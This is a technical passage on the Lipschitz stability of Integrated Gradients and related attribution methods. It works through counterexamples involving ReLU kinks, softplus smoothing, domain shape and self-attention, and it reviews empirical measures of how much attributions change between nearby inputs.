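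Averaging IG over random baselines removes the jump in the original example, but it does not quite restore Lipschitz continuity. Suppose the baseline is (0, c), with c drawn uniformly between −h and h. At the input (1, 1 − d), with d > 0, the average score of feature 1 is

(d/h) · ln(1 + h/d).

This tends to 0 as d shrinks, so there is no longer a jump. Dividing by d gives the average slope between the diagonal and the input, which for h = 0.1 is about 24 at d = 0.01, 46 at d = 0.001 and 69 at d = 0.0001. This slope keeps growing, but only logarithmically. Each single baseline with c ≠ 0 gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constants for baselines close to the kink are so large that the average over baselines has no finite constant.

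Curved kinks can cause trouble even when the baseline is far away from them, because a path can touch one without crossing it. Consider

F(y) = ReLU(y₂ − y₁ − (y₁ − 1/2)²)

with baseline (0, 0). The path to (1, 1) touches the curved kink at (1/2, 1/2) and stays in the region where F is zero. The path to (1, 1 + s), for a small positive s, passes briefly through the region where F is positive. It spends a fraction √(2s + s²) of its length there, and the derivative with respect to y₂ is 1, so

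IG₂ = (1 + s) · √(2s + s²).

The score is continuous, but it grows like a square root. At s = 0.0001 it is already 0.014, which is 141 times the change in input. A network can produce a curved kink if it applies a smooth nonlinear layer before a ReLU, but not if it has only linear layers and ReLUs.

### Replacing the kink with softplus

Softplus replaces the sharp corner of ReLU with a smooth bend:

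softplus(z) = ln(1 + exp(βz))/β.

A larger β gives a sharper bend. Replacing both ReLUs in |y₁ − y₂| with softplus gives a smooth model whose partial derivative with respect to y₁ is tanh(β(y₁ − y₂)/2). This derivative changes gradually from −1 to 1 across the diagonal y₁ = y₂ instead of jumping.

The gradient is now Lipschitz. The model's second derivative with respect to z = y₁ − y₂ is at most β/2. A change of input can move y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions, so the gradient's Lipschitz constant is twice that, L = β. The gradient bound M is very close to 1, and Theorem 4 gives the bound 1 + β/2 for IG₁ on the unit square.

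Here the exact score is also easy to calculate. Averaging the derivative along the path from (0, 0) gives

IG₁(x) = x₁ · 2 ln(cosh(βd/2))/(βd), where d = x₁ − x₂ as before.

For small d, this is approximately βx₁d/4. At (1, 1), the slope is β/4 in x₁ and −β/4 in x₂, so the score's gradient has length √2 · β/4, about 0.35β.

| β | Largest error in F | Bound for IG₁ | Slope of IG₁ at (1, 1) | IG₁ at (1, 0.99) |
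|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 51 | 35 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 501 | 354 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 5,001 | 3,536 | 0.986 |
| ReLU | 0 | none | none | 1 |

For large β, the bound is only about 1.4 times the slope at (1, 1).

The table also shows a tradeoff between accuracy and stable attribution. The smooth model's largest error in F, which occurs on the diagonal, is 2 ln(2)/β, so making the model ten times as accurate also makes its attribution change ten times as fast. Two models can have nearly equal outputs everywhere and still have very different IG scores close to a kink. At β = 100, the smooth model's output is always within 0.014 of the ReLU model's, but its score for feature 1 at (1, 0.99) is 0.24, compared with 1 for the ReLU model.

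### When Integrated Gradients is defined

IG is undefined at the input (1, 1) because the whole path from (0, 0) runs along the diagonal, where the function has a kink and its partial derivatives do not exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) give the same example for max(y₁, y₂) in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

Software still returns scores, because common libraries set the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. Those scores can depend on how the programmer wrote the model. The function max(y₁, y₂) equals both ReLU(y₁ − y₂) + y₂ and ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + y₁. At (1, 1), the first formula gives the scores (0, 1) and the second gives (1, 0). This violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks with equal outputs for all inputs get equal attributions.

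Rademacher's theorem states that a Lipschitz function on an open set is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that the points where it is not differentiable have zero total volume. The theorem applies to every network of linear layers and ReLUs, because these networks are Lipschitz. But a path is a line, which has zero volume in two or more dimensions, so a Lipschitz function can still be non-differentiable along an entire path. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give the example of max(y₁, y₂), which is not differentiable on the line y₁ = y₂.

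They therefore add a condition on the path. IG is complete if F is Lipschitz on an open set containing the path and differentiable at almost every point of the path. The proof follows the one for differentiable models, except that the output along the path may lack a derivative at a negligible set of points. Because this output is Lipschitz in t, its total change still equals the integral of its derivative.

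Lipschitz continuity of F matters in this proof. According to Lerma and Lucas, Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that F is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. This assumption is too weak, because Cantor's staircase function satisfies it and rises from 0 to 1 on the interval [0, 1], yet has derivative zero almost everywhere. With baseline 0 and input 1, the integral in IG would give a score of 0 even though the output changes by 1. The function is not Lipschitz, because it rises by 1/2ᵏ on some intervals of length 1/3ᵏ, and the average slope (3/2)ᵏ grows without limit as k increases.

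For a fixed baseline, the condition of Lerma and Lucas holds at almost every input. By Rademacher's theorem, the points without a gradient have zero volume, so they can take up positive length on only a negligible share of the rays from the baseline. In the counterexample, the exceptions are the points on the diagonal other than the baseline. At the baseline itself, the factor x − x′ is zero in any case.

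A randomly chosen input is thus very unlikely to lie exactly where IG is undefined. The jump, however, occurs between inputs on opposite sides of the diagonal, and IG is defined and complete at both. IG can therefore exist at two neighbouring inputs without their scores being close.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a similar condition to relate the IG scores of ReLU networks to those of their softplus versions. Their result covers networks that combine ReLUs with real-analytic layers, a class of very smooth functions that includes linear layers and softmax. For each such network, they prove that the box contains an open set with the same volume as the box, on which the gradient exists and the softplus gradients converge to it as β grows. If almost all of the path's length lies in this set, the IG scores of the softplus networks converge to those of the ReLU network.

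In the last column of the softplus table, for example, the score at (1, 0.99) rises from 0.025 towards 1, the ReLU score, as β grows. At (1, 1), the path lies on the kink and the result does not apply. The softplus scores there are (0, 0) for every β, so they converge, but the ReLU model has no score to compare them with. For max(y₁, y₂), smoothing the ReLU in either of the two formulas gives (1/2, 1/2) at (1, 1), which splits the score evenly between the tied features and avoids the software's arbitrary choice.

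The limit can be unstable even though the scores converge at each input. For |y₁ − y₂|, the error in IG₁ at (1, 1 − d) is about 1.39/(βd) once βd is large. Reducing the error to 1% therefore requires β to be about 14,000 at d = 0.01 and about 140,000 at d = 0.001. No single β achieves this for every input near the diagonal, and the slope of IG₁ at (1, 1) keeps growing with β. The limit therefore gives the ReLU network's scores but no Lipschitz constant for them.

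### A bound based on the model's output

The main stability theorem in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* would apply to kinked models if IG met its assumption that explanations are Lipschitz in the model's output. If L_f is the model's Lipschitz constant near x, and L_E is the explanation's constant with respect to the output, then noise of length at most r changes the explanation by at most

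L_E · L_f · r

on average. The theorem turns this average change, or drift, into a reliability score of 1/(1 + drift), which is 1 for an explanation that never changes.

The counterexample violates this assumption, as y₁ + y₂ did earlier, but here the attribution is also unstable. The two inputs have the same output, ε/2, but their IG vectors are 2√2 apart, so no finite L_E can satisfy 2√2 ≤ L_E · 0.

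Using the bound anyway would give false reassurance. Suppose someone assumes L_E = 10 for the counterexample and adds noise of length at most 0.01. With L_f = √2, the bound on the drift is 0.14, so the reliability score should be at least 0.88. But if an input near (1, 1) is much closer to the diagonal than the typical length of the noise, symmetric noise moves it across the diagonal about half the time. The actual drift is then about 1.41, and the score is 0.41. Reducing the noise does not help, because inputs still closer to the diagonal have the same drift.

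The assumption holds for IG when the model has only one feature. The attribution is then F(x) − F(x′), so L_E = 1 and the product bound correctly gives the model's Lipschitz constant. With more features, the assumption can still fail even if we use all of a classifier's outputs instead of one, because a continuous function from 150,528 pixel values to 1,000 class scores must give some different images exactly the same scores. The assumption would require those images to have the same explanation.

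An appendix to *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* gives a different result that treats the explanation as a function of the input. If the explanation has a local Lipschitz constant around x, the expected drift is at most that constant times the average length of the noise. In the counterexample, IG has such a constant at every input off the diagonal. Near (1, 1 − ε/2), for example, the scores are (x₁, −x₂), so the local constant is 1.

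But this constant holds only up to the diagonal, about 0.35ε away. The proof assumes that the noise stays within the neighbourhood where the constant holds, while the reliability score uses Gaussian noise, which can be arbitrarily large. The result also assumes that the explanation is stable, so it cannot show which models have stable explanations. Identifying them requires information about the gradient along the path, such as the constant L in Theorem 4 or, for a ReLU network, the distance from the baseline to the kinks.

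## What closed, open, bounded and convex domains change

The proof of Theorem 4 relies on three properties of the box [a, b]: the partial derivative has a largest value M on it, no feature is further from its baseline value than the side length |bᵢ − aᵢ|, and the straight paths from the baseline stay inside. Lundstrom and colleagues derive M from the gradient being "continuous on a bounded domain". Boundedness alone would not guarantee a maximum, but their box is also closed and therefore compact.

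On an open box, which lacks its faces, a maximum may not exist, but Theorem 4 still holds if M is the supremum instead. The supremum is finite because, for any fixed point v in the box,

|∂F/∂xᵢ (u)| ≤ |∂F/∂xᵢ (v)| + L · ‖u − v‖,

and ‖u − v‖ is never larger than the diagonal of the box. An open box is therefore as good as a closed one if the gradient is Lipschitz.

Whether a box is closed or open matters when we know only that F is smooth. On a closed box, a model with continuous second derivatives has a Lipschitz gradient because the norm of its Hessian has a maximum, which can serve as the Lipschitz constant L. On an open box, the second derivatives can grow without limit near the boundary, so the gradient may not be Lipschitz.

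### A smooth function on an open interval

The function F(y) = √y has derivatives of every order on (0, 1), which is bounded and convex but not closed. With one feature and baseline 1/4, completeness gives IG(x) = √x − 1/2. The slope of this score is 1/(2√x), which is 5 at x = 0.01 and 50 at x = 0.0001, and it grows without bound as x approaches 0, so the score has no finite Lipschitz constant on (0, 1).

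Adding the endpoint 0 to the interval does not give a finite Lipschitz constant, because the derivative still grows without limit near 0. A closed interval guarantees stability only if the derivative also stays bounded near the endpoints. Restricting the interval to [0.01, 1] removes the steep part and gives a Lipschitz constant of 5.

Models of prices or chemical concentrations have a similar problem if they take the logarithm of a positive feature, since ln(y) has slope 1/y. Programmers often add a small constant c and use ln(y + c), which is smooth on the closed interval [0, 1]. With c = 0.000001, IG's Lipschitz constant is finite, but it is 1,000,000. The bound from Theorem 4 is about 500,000 times larger than that, because L is 1/c².

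### A closed box with a continuous gradient

On a closed box, a continuous gradient ensures that M exists, but not L. Consider

F(y) = |y₁ − y₂|^1.5

on the unit square with baseline (0, 0). Its partial derivative with respect to y₁ is 1.5 · |y₁ − y₂|^0.5, with the sign of y₁ − y₂. This is continuous and never exceeds 1.5 in absolute value. Along the path, y₁ − y₂ equals td, where d = x₁ − x₂, and the average of t^0.5 is 2/3. Therefore

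IG₁(x) = x₁ · sign(d) · |d|^0.5.

The score is 0 at (1, 1) and √d at (1, 1 − d), so the average slope between these inputs is 1/√d. It is 10 for d = 0.01 and 1,000 for d = 0.000001.

This is milder than the jump for |y₁ − y₂|, where the score changed by 2 however close the inputs were. Here the change in the score does shrink to zero, but more slowly than the change in the input. The proof of Theorem 4 extends to this case. Suppose that, for some power α between 0 and 1,

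‖∇F(u) − ∇F(v)‖ ≤ H · ‖u − v‖^α for all u and v in the box.

The gap between the two paths is still proportional to t, so the proof now averages t^α, which gives 1/(1 + α):

|IGᵢ(x) − IGᵢ(x̄)| ≤ M · ‖x − x̄‖ + |bᵢ − aᵢ| · H/(1 + α) · ‖x − x̄‖^α.

When α = 1, this is Theorem 4. When α = 1/2, as in the example, shrinking the input change by a factor of 100 shrinks the last term only by a factor of 10.

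### Unbounded domains

On an unbounded domain, IG can fail to be Lipschitz even if the gradient is both bounded and Lipschitz. Let F(y) = sin(y₁ − y₂) on the whole plane, with baseline (0, 0). The partial derivatives are ±cos(y₁ − y₂), so M = 1, and the gradient has Lipschitz constant L = 2. The average of cos(td) for t from 0 to 1 is sin(d)/d, which gives

IG₁(x) = x₁ · sin(d)/d.

The factor sin(d)/d changes with x₂ at a rate of up to 0.44, and x₁ multiplies that rate, so the slope of the score grows in proportion to x₁ without limit. At (1000, 998) the scores are about 454.6 and −453.7, although the output is only 0.91 above its value at the baseline.

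Restricting the inputs to a box makes the constant finite again, but it depends on the size of the box:

| Box | Bound for IG₁ from Theorem 4 | True constant of IG₁ |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 10]² | 11 | 5.9 |
| [0, 100]² | 101 | 61 |
| [0, 1000]² | 1,001 | 617 |
| Whole plane | none | none |

The middle row has the same numbers as the earlier example, sin(100(y₁ − y₂))/100 on the unit square, because dividing the middle row's inputs and output by 100 gives that function. A large domain with moderate curvature is therefore equivalent to a small domain with high curvature, and Theorem 4 reflects this by multiplying L by the side length.

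The proof depends on how far feature i is from its own baseline value. If feature 1 must lie between 0 and 1 but feature 2 can be any number, the bound for IG₁ in this example is still 1 + 2/2 = 2. On such a domain, we have to assume separately that M is finite, because a Lipschitz gradient can grow without limit, as the gradient of y² does on the whole line.

The plain input gradient is unaffected because it has no factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. For sin(y₁ − y₂), its Lipschitz constant is 2 on the whole plane. Gradient × Input does have such a factor, and its first score, x₁cos(d), becomes steeper as x₁ grows, as IG₁ does.

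### Paths outside the domain

Lundstrom and colleagues define paths to stay within [a, b]. Sarpong and Commey allow the input space to be any subset of d-dimensional space, but their paths can go anywhere in the full space. Their attributions can therefore depend on how the model behaves at inputs that never occur.

For example, with two binary features, the only valid inputs are the four corners of the unit square, and the models y₁y₂ and y₁²y₂ agree on all of them. But IG at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0) is (1/2, 1/2) for y₁y₂ and (2/3, 1/3) for y₁²y₂. The attributions differ because the IG path passes between the corners, where the models differ and there are no valid inputs.

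For a fixed baseline, the domain only needs to contain the segment from the baseline to each input, which is a weaker condition than convexity. Such a domain is called star-shaped around the baseline. If it is also bounded and L applies to all pairs of points in it, the proof of Theorem 4 works without further changes.

Convexity also lets us derive a value of L from a bound on the Hessian. The usual argument adds up the changes in the gradient along the segment from u to v, so it fails if the segment leaves the domain.

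For a counterexample, start with the open disc of radius 1 and remove the part of the horizontal axis from the left edge to the centre, including the centre. Describe each remaining point by its distance r from the centre and its angle θ from the positive horizontal axis, with θ between −π and π, and let

F = r²θ.

This function is smooth on the slit disc. Its Hessian has norm 1 + 2|θ|, which is below 7.3, and its gradient has norm below 6.4. But the angle θ is close to π just above the slit and close to −π just below it, so F jumps when an input crosses the slit.

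With (1/2, 0) as the baseline, every path stays in the domain, so IG exists at every input. For a tiny positive δ, the score of feature 1 is about π/4, or 0.785, at (−1/2, δ) and about −0.785 at (−1/2, −δ). With δ = 0.001, the inputs are 0.002 apart and the score changes about 785 times as much as the input. The two paths are close together, but for half of their length they run on opposite sides of the slit, where a bounded Hessian does not limit the difference between their gradients.

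The slit disc is also a counterexample to a lemma in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023). According to the lemma, the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function on any open and connected set is the supremum of the norm of its derivative. The slit disc is open and connected, and F has a bounded derivative there but no Lipschitz constant. The lemma is correct for convex open sets, so the counterexample does not affect the paper's bounds for balls.

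### Pixels at the edge of the box

Many pixels are exactly black or white, so the images containing them lie on a face of the image box. The domain extends to only one side of such a pixel's value, so only a one-sided derivative with respect to that pixel exists within the domain. The plain input gradient includes this derivative for every black or white pixel.

IG requires much less, because one-sided derivatives do not affect its result. If a pixel differs from its baseline value, for example because it is white and the baseline is black, its value on the path lies strictly between 0 and 1 except at the two ends, which do not affect the integral. If the pixel is black in both the image and the baseline, it stays on a face of the box for the whole path, but IG multiplies its derivative by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero. The same argument applies to any baseline in the box.

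A one-feature model that clips its input to the range from 0 to 1 has slope 1 within that range and slope 0 outside it. At a white pixel, where the input is 1, the gradient is either 1 or 0, depending on the software's convention, while IG from a black baseline is 1 in either case. Numerical sums for IG can still depend slightly on the convention. If a 20-step sum includes the white endpoint and the software sets the derivative there to 0, the score is 0.95. Evaluating the gradient at the midpoints of the steps avoids both endpoints and gives exactly 1.

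The one-sided derivative must still be finite. For F(y) = √y₁ + y₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (0, 1), the derivative with respect to y₁ is infinite along the whole path. Feature 1 does not change, so its score should be zero, but a computer evaluates zero times infinity as "not a number".

Theorems about open sets can exclude black baselines. Lerma and Lucas require an open set containing the path for completeness, and in their theorem on symmetric features this set is (a, b)ⁿ. For images with pixel values in [0, 1], the set is (0, 1)ⁿ, which excludes the all-black baseline because it is a corner of the closed box. If the network accepts any real numbers as input, we can easily avoid this problem for completeness by choosing a larger open set, such as (−1, 2)ⁿ.

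If the model is defined only on the box, we can drop the features that equal their baseline values and treat F as a function of the others. The path then touches the boundary of the lower-dimensional box only at its ends. Lundstrom and colleagues do something similar in their results for networks with ReLU or max. They take the box with the baseline and the input as opposite corners and define open sets relative to its dimension, so features that stay at their baseline values do not matter.

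### Text embeddings

Text has no natural range like the one from black to white for image pixels. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. The data does not limit how large these numbers can be.

The vocabulary is finite, so a fixed number of tokens allows only finitely many valid inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* therefore argues that restricting inputs to a bounded set is not a significant limitation in practice. For IG, the domain must also contain the points between embeddings. The smallest convex set containing all valid inputs and the baseline is suitable because it is also closed and bounded. But its size depends on the trained embeddings, and it may not contain inputs that someone optimizes directly as vectors.

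The size of the domain matters because dot-product self-attention, used in transformers, is not Lipschitz if the tokens can be arbitrarily large, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020). For each token, this function computes a weighted average of all the tokens after transforming them linearly. The weights come from the dot products between that token and the others, which a softmax turns into positive numbers that add up to 1.

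Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Let the tokens be x₁, ..., x_N, and let the weight of token j in the average for token i be proportional to exp(a · xᵢ · xⱼ), where a is a nonzero constant. If xᵢ = 0, all the weights are 1/N, whatever the other tokens are. The derivative of the i-th output with respect to xᵢ is then

a · Var(x₁, ..., x_N) + 1/N,

where Var is the variance of the tokens. Spreading out the other tokens makes the variance, and hence the derivative, as large as we like.

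With a = 1 and the tokens (0, s, −s), the derivative is 1/3 + 2s²/3:

| s | Derivative of the first output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 67 |
| 100 | 6,667 |

For s = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.05 shifts nearly all the weight to the token with value 100, and the first output rises from 0 to about 99.3.

IG cannot be Lipschitz for such a model on an unbounded domain either. If every score had a finite Lipschitz constant, their sum would have one too, and F would also have one by completeness.

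### Self-attention on compact sets

Kim and colleagues also note that dot-product self-attention is Lipschitz on any compact input space, such as [0, 1]^(N×D), where D is the number of entries in each token, but its Lipschitz constant depends on the range of the inputs. They propose L2 self-attention, which bases the attention weights on distances between tokens instead of dot products. L2 self-attention is Lipschitz on the whole space if the model multiplies both tokens by the same matrix before measuring their distance. Their bound on its Lipschitz constant under the Euclidean norm grows like √N · log N.

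For ordinary self-attention on n tokens, each with norm at most R, Castin and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant by C√n, where C depends on R and the layer's parameters. They prove that the factor √n is necessary for reasonable sequence lengths. For very long sequences, they study another bound that does not depend on n but grows like R² · exp(CR²). An example with a similar growth rate shows that this bound cannot be improved much.

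Typical inputs have smaller local constants than the worst case. In the language models BERT and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues measured a local constant that grew with text length n like n^(1/4) on ordinary text and like √n on inputs built to be difficult. They also prove that, when the number of tokens is fixed and the tokens are very large, almost all inputs have a local constant below a multiple of √n that does not depend on R. The example above is an exception because one of its tokens is exactly zero. If that token were 1 instead, with s = 100, the softmax would give almost all the weight to one token, and the derivative would be practically zero.

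Other results have similar restrictions. *How Smoothing is N-simplicial Attention?* (2025) studies attention generalized to interactions among more than two tokens, and finds that it is Lipschitz on balls but not on the whole space. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) proves a Lipschitz bound for attention on compact domains with a fixed number of tokens. The fixed number matters for explanations of text because such a bound does not cover edits that add or delete a token.

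*Measure Neural Mappings* (2026) limits the distribution of the tokens instead of their size, allowing inputs of unlimited size if very large tokens are sufficiently rare. The Lipschitz constant then depends on the distribution, so it is not a guarantee for every pair of inputs.

These bounds limit how fast the output of attention can change, which helps to bound M, but Theorem 4 also requires L. Self-attention has derivatives of every order, so L is finite on a compact and convex set if the rest of the model is also smooth. L can grow faster than M as the tokens get larger. For the tokens (0, 0, s) in the one-number example, the first derivative at zero is 1/3 + 2s²/9, and the second is 2s³/27 − 4s/9. Since Theorem 4 multiplies L by the side length of the box, its bound for this layer grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the token size.

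Normalization layers can keep the input of attention bounded even when the embeddings are not. Castin and colleagues describe RMSNorm, which rescales each token to a fixed length before applying learned weights, so the radius R depends only on the normalization layer. But RMSNorm divides by the token's length, so it is undefined for a token that is all zeros, and the model's domain excludes that point. Near that point, small changes to a token have large effects. Without learned weights, RMSNorm multiplies a small change perpendicular to a token with 768 entries and length 0.1 by √768/0.1, or about 277.

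With an all-zero baseline, every path starts in this hole. Software usually adds a small constant to the mean square of the entries before taking the square root, which makes the model smooth again but very steep near zero. Suppose a model applies such a layer and then a linear function, with a constant of 0.000001 and a token whose entries have a mean square of 1. Nearly all of the change in output then occurs in the first 1% of the path. A sum with 300 equally spaced steps, ending at x, recovers only about 10% of that change, an error that a completeness check would reveal.

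### Domains and guarantees compared

The table lists what each combination of domain and model implies for IG with a fixed baseline in the domain. Here s is the largest distance between feature i and its baseline value.

| Domain | Condition on F | Guarantee for the score of feature i |
|---|---|---|
| Closed box | Lipschitz gradient | Lipschitz, constant at most M + sL/2 |
| Closed box | Continuous second derivatives | The same, with L the largest norm of the Hessian |
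| Closed box | Continuous gradient | Continuous, but may not be Lipschitz: \|y₁ − y₂\|^1.5 |
| Open box | Lipschitz gradient | Lipschitz, with M as a supremum |
| Open box | Derivatives of every order | May not be Lipschitz: √y |
| Whole space | Bounded and Lipschitz gradient | Constant can grow with distance from the baseline: sin(y₁ − y₂) |
| Bounded, star-shaped around the baseline | Gradient Lipschitz for all pairs of points | Lipschitz, constant at most M + sL/2 |
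| Bounded, star-shaped around the baseline | Bounded Hessian | May jump: r²θ on the slit disc |

Published stability theorems are hard to compare because they assume different domains. Lundstrom and colleagues call a guarantee global if it holds for all inputs in a closed box. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, "globally robust" means that the attribution map is Lipschitz on the whole space. By the second definition, IG is not globally robust for sin(y₁ − y₂), although Theorem 4 gives it a guarantee on every box.

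Taimeskhanov and Garreau restrict inputs to the closed box [0, 1]ᵈ and call this a standard assumption. Myana and colleagues instead assume that F and its gradient are Lipschitz on the whole space. Their bound still contains the distance D between the baseline and the input, so it gives no single constant for all inputs.

Theorems about SmoothGrad also use the whole space, because Gaussian noise can move an input outside any box. The theorem in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* requires the model's output to be bounded everywhere. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) requires a bounded gradient instead.

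Neither condition implies the other, and many models that satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 4 on a box violate both. The next table shows which models meet each assumption, with the unit square as the box and the plane as the whole space.

| Model | Lipschitz gradient on the box | F and gradient Lipschitz on the whole space | Bounded gradient on the whole space | Bounded output on the whole space |
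|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁y₂ | yes | no | no | no |
| y₁ + y₂ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| sin(y₁y₂) | yes | no | no | yes |
| sin(y₁ − y₂) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| \|y₁ − y₂\| | no | no | yes, where it exists | no |

A classifier's probabilities are bounded because they lie between 0 and 1. The logits from which it computes them are often unbounded, even in a network of linear layers and ReLUs, whose gradient is bounded everywhere. Whether a SmoothGrad theorem that assumes bounded output applies can therefore depend on whether the user explains the probabilities or the logits.

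## Measuring the stability of attributions around individual inputs

The constants M and L are rarely known for a trained deep network, and most such networks have kinks, so Theorem 4 seldom gives a usable number. Researchers therefore often measure stability directly, by computing the attribution at an input x and at some of its neighbours and recording how much it changes.

### Three measures and how to compute them

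Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed estimating the local Lipschitz constant of an attribution A at an input x, the largest ratio ‖A(u) − A(x)‖ / ‖u − x‖ over all u within distance ε of x. They chose a local measure because very distant inputs have no reason to share an explanation. The maximum is hard to find because many attribution programs are not differentiable and each evaluation is slow. They therefore used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the ratios found so far and uses it to choose the next neighbour to try. They allowed 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for the slower methods LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of the input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values.

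Their ε was 0.1, but for convenience they searched a box in which every feature could change by up to 0.1, instead of a ball. The corners of this box are 0.1 · √n from x, which is 2.8 for an image with 784 pixels.

Small continuous changes make little sense for categorical features, such as the type of a criminal charge. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola take the maximum over the other test examples within distance ε of x. This search is exact, but it can only find instability between examples in the test set.

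The max-sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues leaves out the division:

max ‖A(u) − A(x)‖, over all u within distance r of x.

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution within a ball of radius r around the input. It can be estimated by sampling random points in the ball and keeping the largest change. Max-sensitivity is at most r times the local Lipschitz constant, and it is finite whenever the attribution scores are bounded, even if the local Lipschitz constant is infinite. But as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* points out, a bound on max-sensitivity does not rule out jumps inside the ball.

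Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use percentage changes so that they can compare methods whose scores have different ranges. Their relative input stability is

max ‖(A(u) − A(x)) / A(x)‖ / max(‖(u − x) / x‖, c),

where the divisions by A(x) and x are feature by feature, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They draw 50 random neighbours for each input and use only those that the model puts in the same class as x. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable attribution.

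### The 2018 study and later measurements

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared seven methods: LIME, SHAP, the input gradient, Gradient × Input, IG, layerwise relevance propagation (which passes the output value backwards through the network) and occlusion (which covers parts of the input and records the change in output). They used only LIME and SHAP to explain random forests on standard tabular datasets, because the other methods need access to the model's internals. They also explained a logistic regression on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, with about 600 test examples as possible neighbours.

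For images, they tested all seven methods on 100 handwritten digits from MNIST. Every method's attributions changed considerably on the digits, LIME's most of all. The search was feasible for only a few ImageNet photographs because of their size. A barely visible change to one of these, a picture of a bull mastiff, moved the network's probability for the correct breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient heatmaps looked very different. They concluded that LIME and SHAP were generally less stable than gradient-based methods.

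Part of that instability may come from the models and the software. A random forest's output is a step function, so a faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly. LIME and sampling-based SHAP also use random samples. If the software draws new ones for each explanation, the difference between A(u) and A(x) does not shrink to zero as u approaches x, so the ratio can become very large even for a linear model.

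In 2019, Yeh and colleagues obtained a different ranking. The table gives their max-sensitivity for three methods, including KernelSHAP, a sampling-based version of SHAP:

| Dataset | Gradient × Input | IG | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1.15 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.93 | not measured |

KernelSHAP was the most stable of the three methods in every test that included it. IG was 6% to 20% more stable than Gradient × Input. IG's advantage is consistent with the bounds, in which averaging along the path halves the curvature term. However, the bounds do not apply to networks with kinks and cannot explain the size of the gap.

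*FRInGe* (2026) measures the stability of IG on six ImageNet networks, with 64 images for each. It adds random noise of at most 0.02 to each input value, scales every attribution vector to length 1, and divides the change in attribution by the length of the noise. The score is the largest ratio over 10 draws. The paper calls this Max Sensitivity, although dividing by the noise length makes it closer to the 2018 measure.

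The ratios look tiny because the noise vector is long. At the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, its length is about 4.5 (6.0 for Inception-v3, which takes larger images). Multiplying by this length gives the approximate change in the scaled attribution:

| Network | Median ratio for IG | Change in attribution of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.083 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.092 | 0.41 |
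| ResNet-101 | 0.083 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.090 | 0.40 |
| VGG-19 | 0.068 | 0.30 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.038 | 0.23 |

Two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2, and they differ by 1.41 if they are at right angles. The changes in the table are therefore substantial for such faint noise. The maximum difference of 2 also limits the ratio to about 2/4.5, or 0.45, however abruptly IG changes. The new method that *FRInGe* proposes had a lower median than IG on ResNet-18 and VGG-19, but a higher one on the other four networks.

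### What a measured ratio can show

The Lipschitz constant is the supremum, over all pairs of inputs, of the ratio of attribution change to input change, so the ratio for any single pair is a lower bound on it. The largest change observed among sampled neighbours is the worst case only for that sample, although *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes it as capturing worst-case instability.

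A measured ratio gives a lower bound on the true constant, and a theorem such as Theorem 4 gives an upper bound, so together they can bracket it. For the softplus version of |y₁ − y₂| with β = 100, IG₁ is 0 at (1, 1) and 0.24 at (1, 0.99), a ratio of 24. The theorem's bound is 51, so the true constant lies between 24 and 51. The measured ratio disproves any claim that the constant is 10, but no number of measured ratios below 30 could prove that the constant itself is below 30, and in fact it is at least 35.

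Sampling also gives a finite estimate when no Lipschitz constant exists. For the original |y₁ − y₂|, if two inputs near (1, 1) lie a distance ε apart on opposite sides of the diagonal, the ratio for IG₁ is about 2/ε. This is finite for any two distinct inputs, and the estimate depends on how close together the sampled inputs are.

For example, take an input that is 0.0000001 from the diagonal, and draw random neighbours uniformly within a radius of 0.01. About half of them land on the other side, and the estimate is 2 divided by the distance to the closest of these. The median estimate is then:

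| Number of random neighbours | Estimate for IG₁ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 550 |
| 50 | 1,200 |
| 5,000 | 12,000 |
| 500,000 | 120,000 |

The true local constant is about 20 million. The estimate grows tenfold whenever the number of neighbours grows a hundredfold, so it mostly reflects how many neighbours were sampled. Repeating a measurement with many more neighbours is therefore a useful check. An estimate that keeps growing may indicate a jump, but an estimate that settles does not rule one out.

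With many features, random neighbours are almost never close to x. If we draw 50 of them uniformly from a ball of radius r around x in 784 dimensions, even the closest is typically more than 0.99r from x. The sampled Lipschitz ratio is then nearly the same as the sampled max-sensitivity divided by r, so it adds no information about smaller distances.

Random noise also rarely points in the direction in which the attribution changes fastest. With 150,528 features, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/388 along any given direction. If an attribution is steep in only one direction, the slope measured at a random neighbour is therefore typically about 1/388 of the steepest slope, whereas an adversary can search for the steep direction.

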